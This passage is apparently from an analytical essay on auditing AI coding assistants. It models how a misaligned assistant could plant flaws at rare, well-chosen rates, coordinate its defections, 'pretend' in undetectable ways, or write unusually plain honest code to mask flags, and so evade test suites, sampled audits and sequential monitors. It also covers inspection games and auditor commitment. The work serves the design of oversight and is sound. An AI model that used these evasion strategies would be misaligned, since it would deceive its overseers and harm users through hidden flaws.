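The left side is the chance that the assistant never defects on its real tasks. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, it equals 1/11, so the best rate is approximately the natural logarithm of 11 divided by 10,000, or about 1 in 4,200. The best rate for an assistant that needs only one success is therefore about a quarter of the rate that maximises the number of flaws.

At this rate it passes the tests 79% of the time. Once released, it defects at least once with probability 10/11, or 91%. Its overall chance of success is 72%. The same calculation for other numbers of tests, still with 10,000 uses, gives:

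| Tests | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Chance of a success after passing | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,200 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,400 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70,000 | 1 in 75,000 | 39% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

The defector's best overall chance depends only on r, the ratio of tests to uses, and equals (r/(r + 1))ʳ/(r + 1). To hold it below 5%, the company needs about seven times as many tests as uses, and to hold it below 1%, about 36 times as many.

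No company could do this for a popular product. Ten million uses would require about 70 million tests, all carefully checked and realistic enough to pass for real use. With 1,000 tests and ten million uses, the defector would choose a rate of about one in a million and succeed 99.9% of the time. It lowers its rate as the period of use grows, because it needs only one success and has more chances to get it. When the assistant was merely accumulating flaws, a longer period of use gave it no reason to change its rate.

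The company can still reduce the danger by testing more, but each reduction takes many extra tests. Starting from 1,000 tests, the first 9,000 extra cut the defector's chance of success from 72% to 25%, and it takes another 60,000 to reach 5%. Once tests far outnumber uses, the chance is roughly 0.37 × M/n, where M is the number of uses and n the number of tests. This matches the flaw-counting model because a defector that expects much less than one success will rarely get a second, which would add nothing here.

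### How precisely a defector must choose

All these figures assume that the assistant finds the best rate and keeps to it, and real models may do neither. The models in *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* could keep to a stated rate, but they failed when they had to work out the best rate themselves without a source of randomness or a hint to make one.

A defecting model does not need to choose its rate precisely. Against 1,000 tests, it plants an average of 3.7 flaws at the best rate, 2.7 at twice that rate and 3.0 at half of it. Any rate between about 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 370 gives at least half of the maximum. If the model needs only one success in 10,000 uses, any rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 gives it at least a 57% chance. It may not need to calculate a rate at all, since training that removes only visible misbehaviour could leave it with one in this range.

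The assistant may also not know how many tests it faces. If it expects 100 and the company runs 1,000, it chooses a rate of about 1% and has a 1 in 21,000 chance of passing. If it expects 10,000 instead, it chooses a rate of about 1 in 10,000, passes 90% of the time and plants 0.9 flaws on average. Both errors reduce the harm, but the first reduces it far more, so a cautious defector that is unsure of the number of tests should lean towards a low rate.

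Drawing the number of tests at random makes matters worse for the company if the assistant cannot recognise tests and knows the odds of the draw. If the company tosses a coin between 100 tests and 1,900, which averages 1,000, the assistant does best by defecting at a rate of about 1%, the best rate against the short suite. It almost always fails the long suite, but the short one lets through so many flaws that the average rises from 3.7 to 18. Any random draw has this effect, because cutting the number of tests raises the pass probability by more than adding the same number lowers it. At every defection rate, a fixed suite of average length therefore lets fewer flaws through than the random draw. Keeping the number of tests secret helps only if the assistant expects fewer tests than it gets.

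Chen and colleagues study randomizing the number of tests for a different purpose. A model that remembered its earlier tasks could count the tests and start defecting once they were over. If it doesn't know when the tests stop, it can't be sure that any particular task is real.

### Coordination between tasks

The formulas treat the model's choice to defect on each task as an independent random draw. Chen and colleagues attribute this independence to the model's lack of memory, since a model that cannot see its earlier choices cannot take them into account. A model with a way to coordinate its choices, such as a persistent memory or consecutive numbers on its tasks, might escape this limit even if it couldn't tell the tests from the real tasks.

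Suppose the assistant could arrange to defect exactly once in its 11,000 tasks, at a random point. It would succeed if that task was one of the 10,000 real ones, a 91% chance, compared with 72% if it decided independently on each task whether to defect. To hold the assistant's chance of success below 5%, the company would need 19 tests for every real use instead of seven. Planning the number of defections matters much less to an assistant that wants to plant as many flaws as possible, because it raises the best average only from 3.7 flaws to 3.9.

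Dependence between tasks can also weaken the audit, even if the model does nothing clever. A company might build its 1,000 tests by writing 20 variants of each of 50 problems. If the assistant treats all 20 variants of a problem alike, the company has effectively run 50 tests. The assistant then does best by defecting on one kind of problem in 51. If real tasks are spread over many kinds, it still passes the audit 37% of the time, but it plants about 196 flaws in 10,000 real tasks, compared with about 10 if the 1,000 tests were independent.

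Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their model too literally. In the model, the company can reduce the harm as much as it likes by adding tests. But they point out that a real assistant could do damage that no number of extra tests would reveal if it can cause harm that the testers do not recognise, or if it can sometimes be certain that a task is real.

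## Auditing a fixed share of actions during use

Auditing the assistant for as long as it is in use changes what it can gain from a low defection rate. Suppose the reviewers read each completed action with probability a, the audit share, and recognise every defection they read. The company withdraws the assistant as soon as the reviewers find one.

### Why the rate drops out

Whenever the assistant defects, the reviewers pick that action with probability a, and its service ends. Otherwise the defection escapes and the assistant carries on. Counting the escapes is like counting tails before the first head with a coin that lands heads with probability a. The average count is

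(1 − a)/a

which is 49 for an audit share of 2%. The actual number depends on luck. The chance of a catch passes 50% at the 35th defection and 95% at the 149th.

The defection rate p does not appear in the formula. On any one action, the assistant has a probability of p(1 − a) of defecting and escaping, and a probability of pa of defecting and getting caught. If it halves its rate, it halves both, so it still gets away with 49 defections on average before the catch. It only spreads them over a longer period. With an audit share of 2%, the averages are:

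| Defection rate | Actions before the catch | Defections that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 49 |
| 1 in a million | 50 million | 49 |

The middle column is 1/(ap). The time needed to catch a defector depends on how many tasks the assistant completes each day. At a million tasks a day, the reviewers catch a one-in-10,000 defector in about half a day. At 1,000 tasks a day they need 500 days, and in that time the company may give the assistant more access or use its code to train a successor. A lower rate therefore gives the defector more time, which may be valuable to it, but does not increase the number of defections it can expect to commit before it is caught.

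An assistant that only wants to plant flaws, and has a limited period of service, should not wait at all. Over M actions, the average number of escapes is

(1 − a)/a × [1 − (1 − ap)ᴹ]

which rises with p. With a 2% share and 10,000 tasks, a rate of 1 in 1,000 yields about 9 flaws, a rate of 1 in 100 yields 42, and defecting every time yields the full 49. Against 1,000 tests before release, by contrast, the model of Kovařík and colleagues favoured a rate of 1 in 1,001.

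For the same number of checks, tests before release are more efficient because a flaw in a test harms nobody. Auditing 2% of ten million actions takes 200,000 reviews. By the earlier formula, 200,000 tests would limit undetected flaws to about 18 in the worst case, compared with 49 for the 2% audit. But the company would have to know in advance how long the assistant would stay in service, and the assistant would have to be unable to tell any of the tests from real work. Auditing a fixed share requires neither. With 1,000 tests alone, a defector could plant 3,700 flaws on average over ten million uses, but the company can also audit 2% of actions during use, which brings that below 49.

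The formula assumes that the company stops the assistant as soon as it commits a defection that is selected for audit. A backlog delays this, which favours assistants that defect more often. If reviewers are 100,000 actions behind, an assistant that defects once in 10,000 actions commits about 10 more defections before anyone reads the one that exposes it, while an assistant that defects once in 100 actions commits about 1,000 more. The formula also assumes that the company stops every copy of the assistant. If it runs 1,000 copies and withdraws only the one it caught, it should expect 49 undetected defections from each copy.

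Auditing a fixed share of actions gives little protection when the model needs to succeed only once. A 2% audit misses the first defection 98% of the time, and a lower defection rate only delays that defection.

### Reviewers who miss some defections

*Sensitivity*, s, is the chance that an audit recognises a defection when it examines one. A catch now requires the reviewers both to pick the defection and to recognise it, which happens with probability as. If each review succeeds or fails independently, as takes the place of a in every formula above, and the average number of escapes becomes

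(1 − as)/(as)

If an audit covers 2% of actions and detects half of the defections it examines, an average of 99 defections go uncaught before the first catch, compared with 49 if it detected every defection it examined. It takes 299 defections to give a 95% chance of at least one catch. If the model defects once in 10,000 actions, the first catch comes after a million actions on average, twice as long as with perfect detection. Doubling the audited share to 4% would exactly offset the lower sensitivity.

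A single figure for sensitivity can mislead, because a defector also chooses what kind of flaw to plant. An obvious back door might be worth one unit to the assistant, with reviewers recognising half of those they read. The assistant can then expect to gain 99 units before it is caught. A subtler weakness might be worth only a tenth as much, but reviewers might recognise only 2% of those they read. About 2,500 of these would escape on average before a catch, for a total of 250 units. The defector's expected gain is roughly proportional to the value of a defection divided by reviewers' sensitivity to it, so an auditor who measured sensitivity on ordinary back doors would underestimate the damage.

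### Harm that reviewers never recognise

In the extreme case, sensitivity is zero. Kovařík and colleagues represent this with a third action besides complying and defecting, called "pretend", in which the misaligned system does whatever best serves its aims without any risk of detection. For example, a coding assistant might choose the one that is easiest to attack from several reputable software libraries. The evaluator cannot distinguish pretending from complying. The system gains less from pretending than from defecting but more than from honest work, so a misaligned system always either pretends or defects.

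This changes the meaning of a result from the test-suite model. There, an assistant that valued a properly completed task at a thousandth of a planted flaw or more never defected and passed all 1,000 tests. The algebra is the same if the assistant gets that value from pretending. It still never defects openly and passes every test, but it does harm on every task. If pretending is worth a hundredth of a flaw per task, the assistant gains the equivalent of 100 flaws over 10,000 tasks, twice what it could expect from open defection under a 2% audit. Over ten million tasks, it gains the equivalent of 100,000 flaws.

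No audit share limits this total. The company would have to improve what its reviewers can recognise, or restrict what the assistant can do.

### Flags that nobody can settle

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, a *false alarm*, in which they mark an innocent action as a defection. So far we have assumed that the company withdraws the assistant after a single finding, but under that rule false alarms would soon leave the company without an assistant.

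If an audit flags 1% of innocent actions and 50% of defections, and nobody can tell afterwards which flags were right, the auditor can only watch the overall flag rate. When the assistant defects once in 1,000 actions, that rate rises from 1% to 1.049%.

Among 247,000 audited actions, an honest assistant would produce about 2,470 flags, with a standard deviation of about 50. An assistant that defects once in 1,000 actions would defect 247 times in that sample and add about 121 flags. That excess is about two and a half standard deviations, roughly where it becomes convincing. If the assistant defects once in 10,000 actions instead, the same audit produces only 12 extra flags, well within normal variation.

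To notice the lower rate, the auditor needs a hundred times as many actions. The extra flags grow in proportion to the number of audits, while the normal variation grows only with its square root. If the excess per audit shrinks tenfold, the number of audits must therefore grow a hundredfold:

| Defection rate | Audited actions needed | Defections among them | All defections, at a 2% audit share |
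|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 247,000 | 247 | 12,350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 million | 2,470 | 123,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 billion | 24,700 | 1.2 million |

A low rate now helps the defector. Each time the defector divides its rate by ten, it commits ten times as many defections before the auditor has enough evidence.

### How evidence accumulates

The figure of 247,000 comes from the theory of sequential tests, in which the auditor reconsiders the evidence after every observation. For each audited action, the auditor calculates a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the assistant is defecting divided by its probability if the assistant is honest. At a defection rate of 1 in 1,000, this ratio is 1.049 for a flagged action and about 0.9995 for an unflagged one. The auditor multiplies the ratios and stops the assistant if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable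 chance of ever stopping an honest assistant. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, so the average logarithm of the ratio when the assistant is defecting measures how fast evidence accumulates. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the example, flags contribute about 0.000502 to this average and unflagged actions subtract about 0.000490, leaving a KL divergence of 0.000012 per audited action.

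A test that keeps its false-alarm probability below α, and is certain to catch the defector eventually, needs on average at least

log(1/α)/KL

observations. Here log(1/α) is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, and the bound comes to 251,000 audited actions. The slightly lower 247,000 comes from an approximation that Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, derives for hidden messages. When p is small, the divergence is close to p²/2 times a constant that depends on how differently innocent and guilty actions look to the observer. For these flags the constant is about 24, so the divergence is about 12p². Dividing the rate by ten divides the evidence per action by a hundred.

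### The sequential detection game

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use this bound to study an agent that chooses its behaviour with the test in mind. The agent may secretly deploy a model other than the reference model a monitor expects, and it collects a reward for each response until the monitor's test stops it. The monitor tries to stop the agent as early as possible while keeping the chance of a false alarm below α.

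The agent's expected total is its average reward per response multiplied by the expected number of responses before detection. If the monitor uses the best test, that number is about log(1/α)/KL, so the total is about

log(1/α) × (average reward)/KL

The agent cannot change α, so it maximises reward per unit of KL divergence. Harris and colleagues show that the agent's best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the reward for that response and β is the highest achievable ratio of reward to divergence. In equilibrium, the agent deploys this model and the monitor tests for it. AI developers already train models in much the same way, with a penalty for divergence from a reference model, but they usually choose the strength of the penalty by trial and error.

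At this equilibrium the agent collects a reward of about β log(1/α). Harris and colleagues prove that, against the monitor's equilibrium test, the agent can get at least that much with any model, as long as evidence builds up against it on average. Each unit of reward then adds the same average amount of evidence against the agent, however quickly it earns the reward. Auditing a fixed share of actions works similarly, because each defection carries the same risk of being caught at every defection rate.

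The result depends on assumptions that matter for a model that defects at a low rate. It assumes that the monitor has a test that would eventually detect any departure from the reference model, which rules out the "pretend" action. It also assumes that the agent can profit, but loses on average if it deploys the reference model. The equilibrium is exact only in the limit as α approaches zero.

The flagging example has a best defection rate only if the assistant loses something by behaving honestly. Let c be the assistant's loss from each action, measured in planted flaws. Its ratio of reward to divergence is then about (p − c)/(12p²), which peaks at p = 2c. If it loses a ten-thousandth of a flaw per action, it should defect twice in 10,000 actions. If it loses nothing by working honestly, the ratio grows without limit as p falls, so the assistant can always do better by defecting more rarely.

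Harris and colleagues tested the theory on a company that hosts an open model and charges by the token, the unit of text that models process. Such a company could earn more by secretly training the model to ramble. The researchers rewarded two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, for writing longer stories from the prompt "Once upon a time". An auditor knew the original model and the company's incentive but not the altered model, so it trained its own version for comparison. The researchers set α to 5% and averaged over 100 trials. The margin in the table is how much the reference model loses per response on average.

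| Model and margin | Stories needed by the auditor | Stories needed if the auditor had the altered model | Auditor's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Llama, 0.01 | 6.61 | 2.49 | 6% |
| Llama, 0.1 | 5.31 | 1.89 | 1% |
| Llama, 0.2 | 4.40 | 1.75 | 3% |

Knowing the company's incentive clearly helped. A cruder test, which mixed several candidate models without working out which one the company would prefer, took 6 to 20 stories for Llama and raised false alarms in 9% to 20% of trials.

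These detection times are far shorter than the 247,000 audits in the flagging example, mainly because the change to the model affected every story. The auditor could also calculate exactly how probable each story was under the honest model. A company that suspects its coding assistant of defecting has no honest copy to compare it with, and a model that rarely defects leaves nearly all of its responses unchanged.

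### Substituting a model on a few requests

Researchers who audit hosted models have studied a case closer to the rare defector, in which a provider advertises an expensive model but sends some requests to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists random mixing of the two models as one way a provider could obscure the evidence. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures how the chance of detection changes with the share of responses that come from a compressed version of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies small shares as the hardest case and the one that matters commercially, because the provider saves money while most customers receive what they paid for.

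*API-TAIL* also notes that an honest provider may run the advertised model with different settings from the auditor's, which the flagging example did not account for. The provider's answers can then differ from those of the auditor's copy without any substitution, and an auditor who ignores this will accuse honest providers.

An auditor of flags faces the same problem if it does not know the innocent flag rate exactly. If an honest assistant could produce flags on anywhere from 0.95% to 1.05% of actions, a rate of 1.049% is not evidence of defection, however many actions the auditor reads. The 247,000 audits would be enough only if the auditor already knew that the innocent rate was 1%.

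### The square-root law

Engineers who study hidden radio signals have worked out how much a sender can get past an observer of this kind. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a message without Willie noticing that she is transmitting. Willie is listening through random noise. Alice shares a secret with Bob and keeps her signal weak enough to pass for noise.

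Bash and colleagues prove that in n uses of the channel, Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping Willie's test little better than guessing. If she sends more than that order of magnitude, then as n grows, either Willie becomes certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Alice is protected for the same reason as the rare defector. For a small departure from normal behaviour, the evidence in each observation grows with the square of the departure. Alice can therefore keep the total evidence constant over n observations by making her signal power proportional to 1/√n, and the number of bits she sends over those n uses is then proportional to √n.

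A defector has an easier task than Alice, because a planted flaw works without anyone having to decode it. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) is closer to the auditing case, because the adversary hides a number of jobs. Bob secretly adds jobs to a queue that is serving Willie's, and Willie observes how many jobs the queue serves, or how long it stays busy, before it is next empty. Again, the number of jobs Bob can hide grows with the square root of the number of observations.

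In the flagging example, the law implies that reading fifty times as many actions reduces the number of defections only about sevenfold. Over ten million actions with a 2% audit share, an assistant could defect about once in 900 actions, or about 11,000 times, without the auditor expecting to have enough evidence by the end. If the auditor read all ten million actions, the assistant would have to drop to about one defection in 6,400 actions, which would still be almost 1,600 defections.

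An assistant may also behave well at first and start defecting later. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an auditor that watches indefinitely for such a change. The auditor's test keeps a running total of the evidence, starts again whenever the total falls below zero and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold so that false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average. For an ordinary fault, the average detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. An adversary that knows γ can choose a change so slight that the delay is of the same order as γ.

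Such an adversary does the most damage by defecting at a low rate, but not the lowest possible. Ramtin and colleagues show that, under conditions that cover the flagging example, damage is greatest when γ times the KL divergence stays roughly constant. If damage is proportional to the defection rate, the maximum damage is of order √γ. If an auditor of flags accepts one false alarm per million audited actions, their formula gives a most damaging defection rate of about 1 in 1,500. The defector then commits about 157 defections among the audited actions before the alarm, or about 7,800 in all if 2% of actions are audited. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would allow ten times as many defections.

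The square-root law holds only when the observer's evidence is ambiguous. Bloch shows that if a hidden signal produces exactly the same observations as silence, the amount Alice can hide grows in proportion to n. This corresponds to the "pretend" action, whose harm also grows in proportion to the length of service. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) find the same growth when Alice can combine several detectable signals so that together they look like silence.

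An assistant might do something similar by writing its honest code so plainly that it gets fewer flags than usual. If it defects once in 1,000 actions, it needs to lower the flag rate on its innocent work only from 1% to about 0.951% to keep the overall rate at 1%. An auditor who counts flags would never notice, and the assistant could keep defecting at that rate indefinitely.

### Following up each flag

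If some observation is impossible unless Alice is transmitting, seeing it once proves that she transmitted, however much innocent noise surrounds it. Wang and colleagues point out that she should never send a signal that could produce such an observation, because the KL divergence would become infinite. If she has no other signal to use, she cannot send anything useful in secret.

Auditors can create observations of this kind by investigating each flag until they know whether the action was a defection. In the example, a 2% audit of ten million actions produces about 2,000 false flags. If investigators correctly clear all of them, the company can again withdraw the assistant at the first confirmed defection. With 50% sensitivity, an average of 99 defections escape before then, whatever rate the assistant chooses. About 11,000 escape if the auditor only counts flags. If investigators confirm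 only some of the real defections they investigate, sensitivity falls further, but a low rate still gives the assistant no advantage.

A proven vulnerability is conclusive, however, only if an honest assistant would not have produced it. Follow-up is still very useful when a few honest mistakes are indistinguishable from defections. Suppose that investigators continue to identify half of the defections they examine, but now wrongly condemn only 1 innocent action in 100,000. The bound from sequential testing, with α again at 5%, gives approximately these numbers of audited defections before the auditor has enough evidence:

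| Defection rate | Flags on 1% of innocent actions | Findings on 1 in 100,000 innocent actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 247 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,470 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24,700 | 28 |
| 1 in a million | 247,000 | 244 |

Defecting more rarely helps the assistant a little at first, but it helps a lot only when defections become rarer than the honest mistakes that resemble them. At one defection per million actions, those 244 defections would take about 244 million audited actions, or about 12 billion actions in all at a 2% audit share.

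## Inspection games: how an auditor should choose when the other side chooses too

So far we have treated the audit share as fixed, at 2% for example. In practice the company chooses it and can change it. Reviews cost money, and a manager who has seen only clean reviews for a year will be tempted to order fewer. A strategic defector can anticipate that decision as well as the audits. In an inspection game both parties choose, so the audit share and the defection rate depend on each other.

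### One task, two choices each

In a single coding task, the assistant either complies or defects, and the auditor decides whether to audit without knowing which. Suppose the assistant gains 1 from an unaudited defection and loses 9 from an audited one. The auditor loses 1 by auditing and 20 from an unaudited defection, and an audit prevents that harm.

| | Assistant complies | Assistant defects |
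|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | Auditor −1, assistant 0 | Auditor −1, assistant −9 |
| Auditor does not audit | Auditor 0, assistant 0 | Auditor −20, assistant 1 |

No pair of fixed choices lasts here, just as none did for the Munich ticket inspectors, so the equilibrium is a pair of probabilities. If the auditor audits with probability a, a defection is worth

(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a

to the assistant. Below an audit share of 10% the assistant does best by defecting every time, and above 10% it does best by never defecting. At exactly 10% it is indifferent. In general, an assistant that gains g from an unaudited defection and loses L from an audited one is indifferent at a share of g/(g + L).

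The auditor makes a similar calculation. If the assistant defects with probability p, the auditor loses 20p on average by skipping the audit and 1 by auditing. These losses are equal when p is 5%. In equilibrium, then, the auditor audits 10% of tasks and the assistant defects on 5%.

The 5% defection rate is the cost of an audit divided by the harm an audit prevents when it catches a defection, so it does not depend on what the assistant gains or loses. If the assistant defected more often, each audit would on average prevent more harm than it cost, and the auditor would check everything. The equilibrium rate is the highest one at which the auditor is still content to check only some tasks. If an undetected flaw did a million times as much harm as an audit costs, the equilibrium rate would be one in a million.

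The assistant's aims did matter against a fixed test suite, because there the company had chosen its plan in advance and could not respond.

### Heavier penalties lower auditing

Suppose the company raises the assistant's penalty for a caught defection from 9 to 99. The equilibrium audit share falls from 10% to 1%, because auditing 1% of tasks is now enough to make the assistant indifferent between defecting and complying. The equilibrium defection rate stays at 5% because the auditor's payoffs have not changed. With fewer audits, undetected defections rise slightly, from 4.5% of tasks to 4.95%.

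A heavier penalty may well discourage defection at first. But if the assistant defects on fewer than 5% of tasks, audits are no longer worth running, so the auditor cuts them until defection becomes attractive again.

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) describes the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which is to treat an opponent who makes decisions as if they were part of nature. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, because the weather does not respond, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who are also making decisions. Tsebelis concludes that when crime and law enforcement form a game with no equilibrium in fixed choices, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour.

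The company can therefore reduce defection by changing the auditor's payoffs. If audits cost half as much, the equilibrium defection rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, while the audit share stays at 10%. Who receives the penalty also matters. In the Munich example, doubling the fine would halve fare dodging, from one passenger in ten to one in twenty, but only because the operator keeps the fine and so gains more from each catch.

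Tsebelis's argument drew objections almost immediately. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis debate whether a single game between two players is an adequate model, and Bianco argues for a repeated game. His objection matters for AI audits because an assistant that the company catches loses its chance to defect later.

### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on 196 people in Leipzig. Subjects earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four. Two players in each group could steal from each other, and the other two could each pay to find out whether one of them had stolen. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in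 half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between sessions.

The equilibrium predicts that subjects will steal half the time under either penalty, and that inspectors will check 83% of the time when the penalty is light and 20% when it is heavy. In the experiment, inspectors did check less under the heavy penalty, but the drop was smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, and in the statistical analysis it responded to the penalty more strongly than inspection did.

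These two departures from the theory are consistent with each other, because inspectors under the heavy penalty checked more than 20% of the time, and the best response to such inspectors is to stop stealing. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully strategic. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, which appears to use the same data, adds that subjects learned only slowly from their opponents' behavior.

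The other half of the prediction was somewhat more accurate. In an experiment with 200 subjects, Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave some inspectors larger rewards for catching thieves. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, although in equilibrium they should have stayed the same. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents'.

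Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked in *Opening the Black Box* what potential offenders infer from a penalty. They put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take a donation intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose a probability of detection from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. Depending on the version of the experiment, the third member, the enforcer or a random draw set the penalty. The first member knew the penalty but not the probability of detection.

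When a person had set the penalty, enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties, the opposite of the equilibrium prediction. But these enforcers earned nothing from a catch, so their choices are weak evidence of how an auditor who weighs costs against results would behave. A more useful finding here is that the takers' guesses about detection were, on average, the same whatever the penalty.

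### Training a solver and an auditor together

A similar game can arise when a language model is trained, even if the model does not reason about its opponent. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge each answer. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. They assume training gives the solver some extra reward for misbehaving, because ordinary training can favour a persuasive wrong answer over an admission of ignorance.

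Their equilibrium has the same form as the one above. The auditor challenges with a probability equal to the solver's temptation divided by the difference between its rewards for good and bad audited answers. The solver behaves well with probability

(catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

With a temptation of 1, a difference of 10, a catch reward of 20, an audit cost of 1 and no false-alarm penalty, the auditor challenges 10% of answers and the solver misbehaves in 5%. A false-alarm penalty of 4 would raise misbehaviour to 21%, because a challenge is then worthwhile only if misbehaviour is more common. A company that disciplines its reviewers for raising unnecessary concerns should expect the same effect.

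Agarwal and colleagues point out that models that learn gradually may not settle at this equilibrium, so they change the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight reward schemes, lets both models train under it, measures the results on separate problems, and then picks again.

They tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could propose a test that it expected the program to fail. With changing rewards, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. That share ended near 60% with either of two fixed reward schemes, and at 62.2% when they trained only the solver.

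The solver achieved part of this improvement by declining more problems. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one trained with a fixed scheme, but it also solved fewer problems. Each figure comes from a single training run. The wrong programs were also common, not rare failures chosen to escape the auditor. The experiment supports changing the rewards as the two models adapt, but it does not show that this would deter a strategic defector.

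### Binding the auditor in advance

In the two-by-two game, the auditor loses an average of 1 per task at equilibrium. Of this loss, 0.1 comes from auditing and 0.9 from the harm done by undetected defections.

Now suppose the auditor can make a *commitment*: it announces an audit share of slightly more than 10% and is bound to carry it out. The assistant then loses by defecting, so it complies, and the auditor's only loss is the 0.1 from auditing. The auditor audits almost exactly as much as before, but its total loss is a tenth as large.

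The auditor gains from announcing its audit rate only if it cannot change the rate later. Once the assistant complies on every task, each audit looks like a waste of money, and an auditor free to change its mind would stop. An assistant that foresaw this would not believe the announcement. The assistant cannot gain a similar advantage by announcing its own defection rate, since it would have to admit that it intends to break the rules.

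Maschler worked out this advantage for arms inspections in 1966. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends his analysis and describes an inspector who leaves each decision to a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. An AI company could approximate this by paying an outside auditor in advance for a fixed share of reviews and using a public source of random numbers to select them.

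Commitment also removes the penalty paradox:

| Loss when caught | Audit share | Auditor's average loss without commitment | Auditor's average loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their agents apply for benefits or loans and may lie about their circumstances. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Even so, a heavier penalty never hurts the auditor. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its audits and spend less without changing any applicant's incentives.

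Das and colleagues also show that a small change in the share of claims audited can greatly change the auditor's payoff. In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming the larger amount is 4. If the audit share is a, an applicant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4a by lying, which is less than 1 when a is above 25%. Just above 25%, everybody tells the truth and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case the auditor's payoff drops to 0.25. No exact optimum exists, because the auditor can always improve on a share above 25% by moving slightly closer to 25%.

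If the auditor in the coding example reviews exactly 10% of tasks, the assistant is indifferent about defecting and might defect on every task, in which case the auditor would lose 18.1 on average. The auditor gives up only an extra 0.01 per task by moving to 11%. It needs a much larger margin if it is unsure of the assistant's payoffs. If a defection is really worth 3 to the assistant, the threshold is 25%. The auditor also has to review a larger share to make up for defections that reviewers read but fail to recognise.

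The same threshold makes a small budget almost useless when the auditor spreads it evenly. If the auditor checks 5% of all work, the assistant in the example does best by defecting every time. The auditor would do better to announce that it will check 11% of login code and other sensitive work and leave the rest unchecked, provided sensitive work is less than half of the total. Das and colleagues similarly find that an auditor with high costs may do best by tolerating some lies. They also find that, under fairly mild conditions, an auditor gains nothing by adjusting its audits to the overall pattern of claims instead of fixing them in advance.

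All of this requires the assistant to know the audit share and believe it. The experiment by Friehe and colleagues suggests that a visible penalty is a poor substitute for telling people the probability of detection, and a company has no obvious reason to expect a model to infer that probability better than people do.

### When the assistant can count the audits

An auditor with a fixed number of audits must decide when to use them. Dresher studied this problem for the RAND Corporation in 1962, with arms-control treaties in mind. In his game, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The other party sees each inspection and can violate the treaty at most once. Von Stengel's version of the game allows several violations with different rewards.

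An example game has three periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, so von Stengel's "penalty factor", the penalty divided by the reward, is 1. The game ends if the violator is caught, and the inspector loses whatever the violator gains. Working backwards from the last period gives the solution.

With one period left, the violator complies if the inspector still has its inspection and violates safely if not. With two periods left and the inspection unused, suppose the inspector inspects now with probability a. A violation now is worth (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a. If the violator waits, then with probability a the inspector uses its inspection now and the violator gains 1 in the last period. Otherwise the violator gains nothing, so waiting is worth a. The two options are equal when a = 1/3, and the position is then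 worth 1/3 to the violator.

With three periods left, violating now is again worth 1 − 2a. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspector inspects and 1/3 if it does not:

1 − 2a = a + (1 − a)/3

The solution is a = 1/4, so the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. The game's value to the inspector is −1/2.

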